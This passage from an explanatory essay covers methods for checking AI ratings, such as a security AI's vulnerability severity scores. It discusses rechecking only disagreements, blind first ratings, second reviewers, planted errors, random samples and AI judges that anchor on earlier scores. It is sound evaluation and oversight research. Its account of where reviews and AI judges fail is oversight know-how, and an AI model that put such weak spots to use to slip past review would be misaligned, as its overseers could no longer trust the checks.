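### Rechecking only the disagreements

Another problem is discrepant analysis, in which researchers recheck only the cases where two tests disagree and then recalculate the agreement rate. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns against this and works through an example with 220 patients.

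| New test | Older test | Patients | Patients for whom the new test is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The two tests agree for 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A researcher rechecks the nine disagreements with a definitive test, which supports the new test in eight cases. Counting those eight as agreements raises the rate to 99.5%. But the new test is right for only 212 patients, or 96.4%, because both tests are wrong for seven of the patients on whom they agree, and the researcher never rechecks those patients.

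This procedure can't lower the agreement rate, because it can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even settling disagreements by coin toss would raise the rate. A coin toss would favor the new test in about half of the nine disagreements, which would bring the agreement rate to about 98%.

Laboratories still recheck in this way. *Inter-platform agreement and diagnostic performance of the automated LIAISON® chemiluminescence immunoassay* compares two tests for pneumococcal bacteria. The tests disagreed for 47 of 318 patients. The researchers repeated one of the tests for those 47, which resolved 16 disagreements and raised agreement from 85% to 90%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigates disagreements but leaves the original performance figures unchanged. This is better practice because readers learn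 why the tests disagreed without getting an inflated score.

If a security firm had a senior analyst recheck only the severity ratings that differed from the AI's, and reported the revised figures, it would inflate its agreement rate. To estimate accuracy, the firm would also have to recheck a random sample of the ratings that agreed. This sample may need to be large, because shared errors can be rare. In the FDA's example, a researcher who rechecked 50 of the 211 agreements would have about a 15% chance of missing all seven shared errors.

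### What different checks can catch

Evaluators can choose among several better checks, each of which misses some kinds of error.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the AI's answer | Deference to the AI | Errors that the reviewer and the AI share | The reviewer starts without the AI's help |
| Two independent human ratings | Inconsistency between reviewers | Errors that both reviewers make | Twice the reviewing time |
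| Planted errors with known answers | Deference and inattention | Kinds of error that nobody planted | Preparing realistic errors |
| Random samples that include findings the AI rated low or rejected | Serious findings that the AI underrated | Errors in the reviewers' own ratings | Time spent on minor findings |
| Later outcomes | Ratings that events contradict | Attacks nobody noticed and harm somebody prevented | Long delays |

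### Rating before seeing the AI's answer

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports the most relevant experiment on asking experts to answer before they see the AI's answers. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers immediately. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

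| | Saw the AI's answers immediately | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Abnormalities flagged by the AI that the radiologist also marked | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Median time per X-ray | 139 seconds | 152 seconds |

The overall agreement rates understate the AI's influence. The AI flagged only 11% of the possible abnormalities, so a radiologist who never marked anything would still have matched it 89% of the time.

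The influence is clearest around the AI's cutoff. The software displayed a red triangle when the AI was at least 60% confident of an abnormality. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start marked 20% of the abnormalities just below this cutoff and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answers marked 25% and 40%. Such a small difference in the AI's confidence can't justify much of the jump from 20% to 48%, so the triangle itself probably swayed people.

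The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. They probably ignored some good advice, because the AI alone was 94% accurate. For abnormalities with relatively clear answers, radiologists who saw the AI's answer immediately were more accurate than those who answered first when the AI was right (96% compared with 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% compared with 66%). In such a small group, these accuracy differences could be due to chance.

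Experiments with non-experts have had mixed results. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen found that people made slightly better predictions when they answered first, while an earlier experiment by Fogliato's own group found no difference in anchoring or performance. Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than the AI's explanations did, but mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking. Participants also disliked them, and *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes that the most effective methods got the lowest ratings from users.

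*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the team had customised for discussing diagnoses. Physicians who consulted it from the start scored 85%, and those who answered alone before consulting it scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians often revised their answers. After they saw the AI's response, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

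These null results concern the quality of the final decision. Even if answering first doesn't improve that decision, it is useful for measuring an AI because it records what the reviewer thought without the AI's help. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes how researchers compare people's first and final answers to measure their reliance on AI. A security firm could also collect both ratings, calculate its agreement rate from the first, and send the final one to the maintainer.

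The final ratings shouldn't count as further independent evidence for the AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that, among 27 people analyzed, those who were less confident in their first answer were more likely to switch to the AI's, even after the researchers accounted for whether either answer was right. A switch may therefore reflect the reviewer's confidence more than the AI's accuracy.

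Blind ratings are harder for the reviewer. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* says they leave people to apply a complex scoring guide without support. It cites research by Shankar and colleagues (2024) in which people changed their criteria as they graded more answers. A reviewer might then rate early and late answers by different standards, which would cause some of the apparent disagreement with the AI. Practice cases could reduce this, provided they don't reveal the AI's ratings.

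### Second reviewers and planted errors

Adding a second blind reviewer shows how often human reviewers agree with each other, which gives a baseline for judging an agreement rate. For example, Alkhattab and Bokhary describe a comparison in which two specialists independently read 1,717 dental X-rays and disagreed on 22% of the teeth.

A firm can estimate how often reviewers agree by having two people review a random sample instead of every finding. If they agree on 80% of a sample of 200, the rate across all findings is probably within about six percentage points of that. Both reviewers must work without seeing the AI's rating, or they may copy the same errors from it. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who corrected a machine's labels made more systematic errors than people who labelled from scratch.

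Planted errors test whether reviewers are paying attention. The evaluator changes some of the AI's ratings to ones known to be wrong, mixes them with the rest, and counts how many the reviewer corrects. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors when working independently would be expected to catch 35 of 50 planted errors. If the same reviewer copied 70% of the AI's ratings and judged the rest independently, they would be expected to catch about ten or eleven. The evaluator could easily tell these results apart, whereas a high agreement rate would be consistent with either way of working.

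The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught most typos but missed most misapplied rules, so a test that used only typos would have made them look far more careful than they were. For severity ratings, an evaluator could confirm that an attack needs a password, then plant a claim that it doesn't. Planting an error is harder when experts disagree about a judgment, because nobody can be certain that the changed rating is wrong. The evaluator must also remove the planted errors before the ratings reach maintainers or doctors.

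Timing reviewers is cheaper but much less informative. In the emissions experiment, participants' total time on the task had almost no correlation with their accuracy. Slower participants were more accurate once the researchers adjusted for other factors, but a firm still couldn't identify a careless reviewer from time alone.

### Random samples and later outcomes

Reviewers who check only the findings that an AI rates as serious can't discover how many serious ones it missed. Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that this bias makes a test appear to detect more of the true cases than it does.

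Suppose an AI rates 100 flaws as serious and 900 as minor. Reviewers check the 100 and confirm 90. If they stop there, the AI appears to have missed no serious flaws. They then check a random 100 of the 900 and find five serious flaws. Because they checked only one in nine, each of the five counts nine times, which suggests that there are about 45 serious flaws among the 900. The AI therefore found about 90 of 135 serious flaws, or two thirds.

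Checking flaws that look minor takes reviewers' time away from more urgent ones, but it could catch some that the AI badly underrated. In Anthropic's November table, the firms gave a "critical" rating to three of the 34 findings that Claude had rated low. Those 34 weren't a random sample, so they can't show how common such mistakes are among the thousands of findings that the firms haven't reviewed. The sample that people check should also include suspected flaws that the AI rejected, because a second agent filters Claude's reports before people see them.

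Later outcomes can reveal errors that every reviewer shares. An attack on a flaw that all the reviewers rated low-severity would show that they had underestimated it, and a patient who collapses in the waiting room may have needed a more urgent rating. A patch is better evidence that a flaw exists than that it is severe, because maintainers also fix trivial bugs, especially those that are easy to fix.

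Outcomes can depend on the AI's rating too, just as a triage level can affect how doctors treat a patient. If a maintainer patches a flaw within a day because the AI rated it critical, the quick patch can't confirm that the flaw was critical.

An outcome must also match the judgment the evaluator wants to test. Two of the studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed compared an AI's reading of dental X-rays with the result of treatment three or nine years later. These results didn't depend on anyone's reading of the original X-ray, but they could show only how well the AI predicted treatment outcomes, not how well it detected disease.

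### Using a second AI as the reviewer

A second AI can review findings much faster than people can, but it may be swayed by an earlier rating. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight language models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. About 185,000 of the 192,000 evaluations produced a usable score. In one version, the models received the task, the text and a scoring guide. In another, they also received a note saying the text was a revision and giving an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had chosen that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text.

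Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they received the earlier score. The average drop ranged from about 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which passed 22 percentage points fewer of the texts. The effect averaged only 0.05 points for code reviews, compared with around 0.3 for creative writing, factual answers or summaries. This is mildly reassuring for vulnerability research, but the experiment included only five code reviews and didn't test judgments of severity. All eight models are also more than a year old, so current ones may behave differently.

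Some of the effect may not be ordinary anchoring. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Ordinary anchoring should have produced a larger drop with the 1.0. On one summary, however, higher earlier scores did lead GPT-4.1 to give higher new ones. The note about the revision and the attempt number may also have affected the scores, and the experiment can't fully separate these influences.

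Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages that people had checked for compliance with a company's rules. An older AI had labelled 222 of the messages wrongly. GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6% of these correctly when it couldn't see the old label, but 11.3% when it could. The researchers then attached wrong labels to the other 219 messages. GPT-4.1 had labelled 167 of these correctly without seeing a previous label, and it switched to the wrong label for 17 of them (10%).

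Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier ratings helped in one test but not in another. When the 219 messages had wrong labels attached, the warning kept its accuracy at 74.4%, the same as without the labels. When GPT-4.1 scored a summary, the earlier score lowered its rating by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63 points.

AI reviewers can also be influenced by people's answers. Everett and colleagues told their diagnostic AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. In a sample of cases where the AI had received that answer, its own list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's 48% of the time, compared with 3% in comparable cases where it hadn't. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the trial, but it suggests that telling an AI to work independently is a poor substitute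 for withholding the other answer.

An evaluator can withhold an earlier rating from an AI more easily than from a person, by leaving it out of the prompt and starting a new session. The evaluator can also run the same case with and without the rating to measure its influence. Other parts of the prompt still need testing. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores can shift with details such as the order of the scoring guide or the score attached to an example answer. A second AI with similar training may also make the same mistakes as the first, even without seeing the first one's rating.

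### The case for showing reviewers the AI's rating

Hiding the AI's rating can make the final decisions worse when the AI is better than the reviewer. Suppose again that 20 of an AI's 100 ratings are wrong and a reviewer working independently would correct 14 of them. This time, the reviewer would also wrongly change 20 of the 80 correct ratings, leaving 74 right, compared with the AI's 80. If the reviewer saw the AI's ratings and copied 70% of them, about 78 would be right, because the reviewer would introduce fewer new errors, though they would also catch fewer of the AI's.

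The trial by Everett and colleagues gives this argument some support. Physicians who had only conventional resources scored 75%, well below either group's score with the AI. Physicians who used the AI from the start did about nine percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered alone first. They also spent about a minute less on each case, although this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the time difference grew to about a minute and a half and became statistically significant.

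The veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's answers before giving their own felt that it made them faster, even though their average time per X-ray was almost the same as that of those who answered first. They were also more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Seeing its answer first may therefore help reviewers notice which cases need more attention.

A firm can get most of these benefits and still measure the AI properly by hiding its rating for only some findings. A firm reviewing 6,000 findings could choose 300 at random for blind review and show the AI's rating for the other 5,700. The agreement rate for the 300 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. That is precise enough to tell whether reviewers who agree with the AI 88% of the time when they see its rating would still agree 88% of the time without seeing it, or only 60%.
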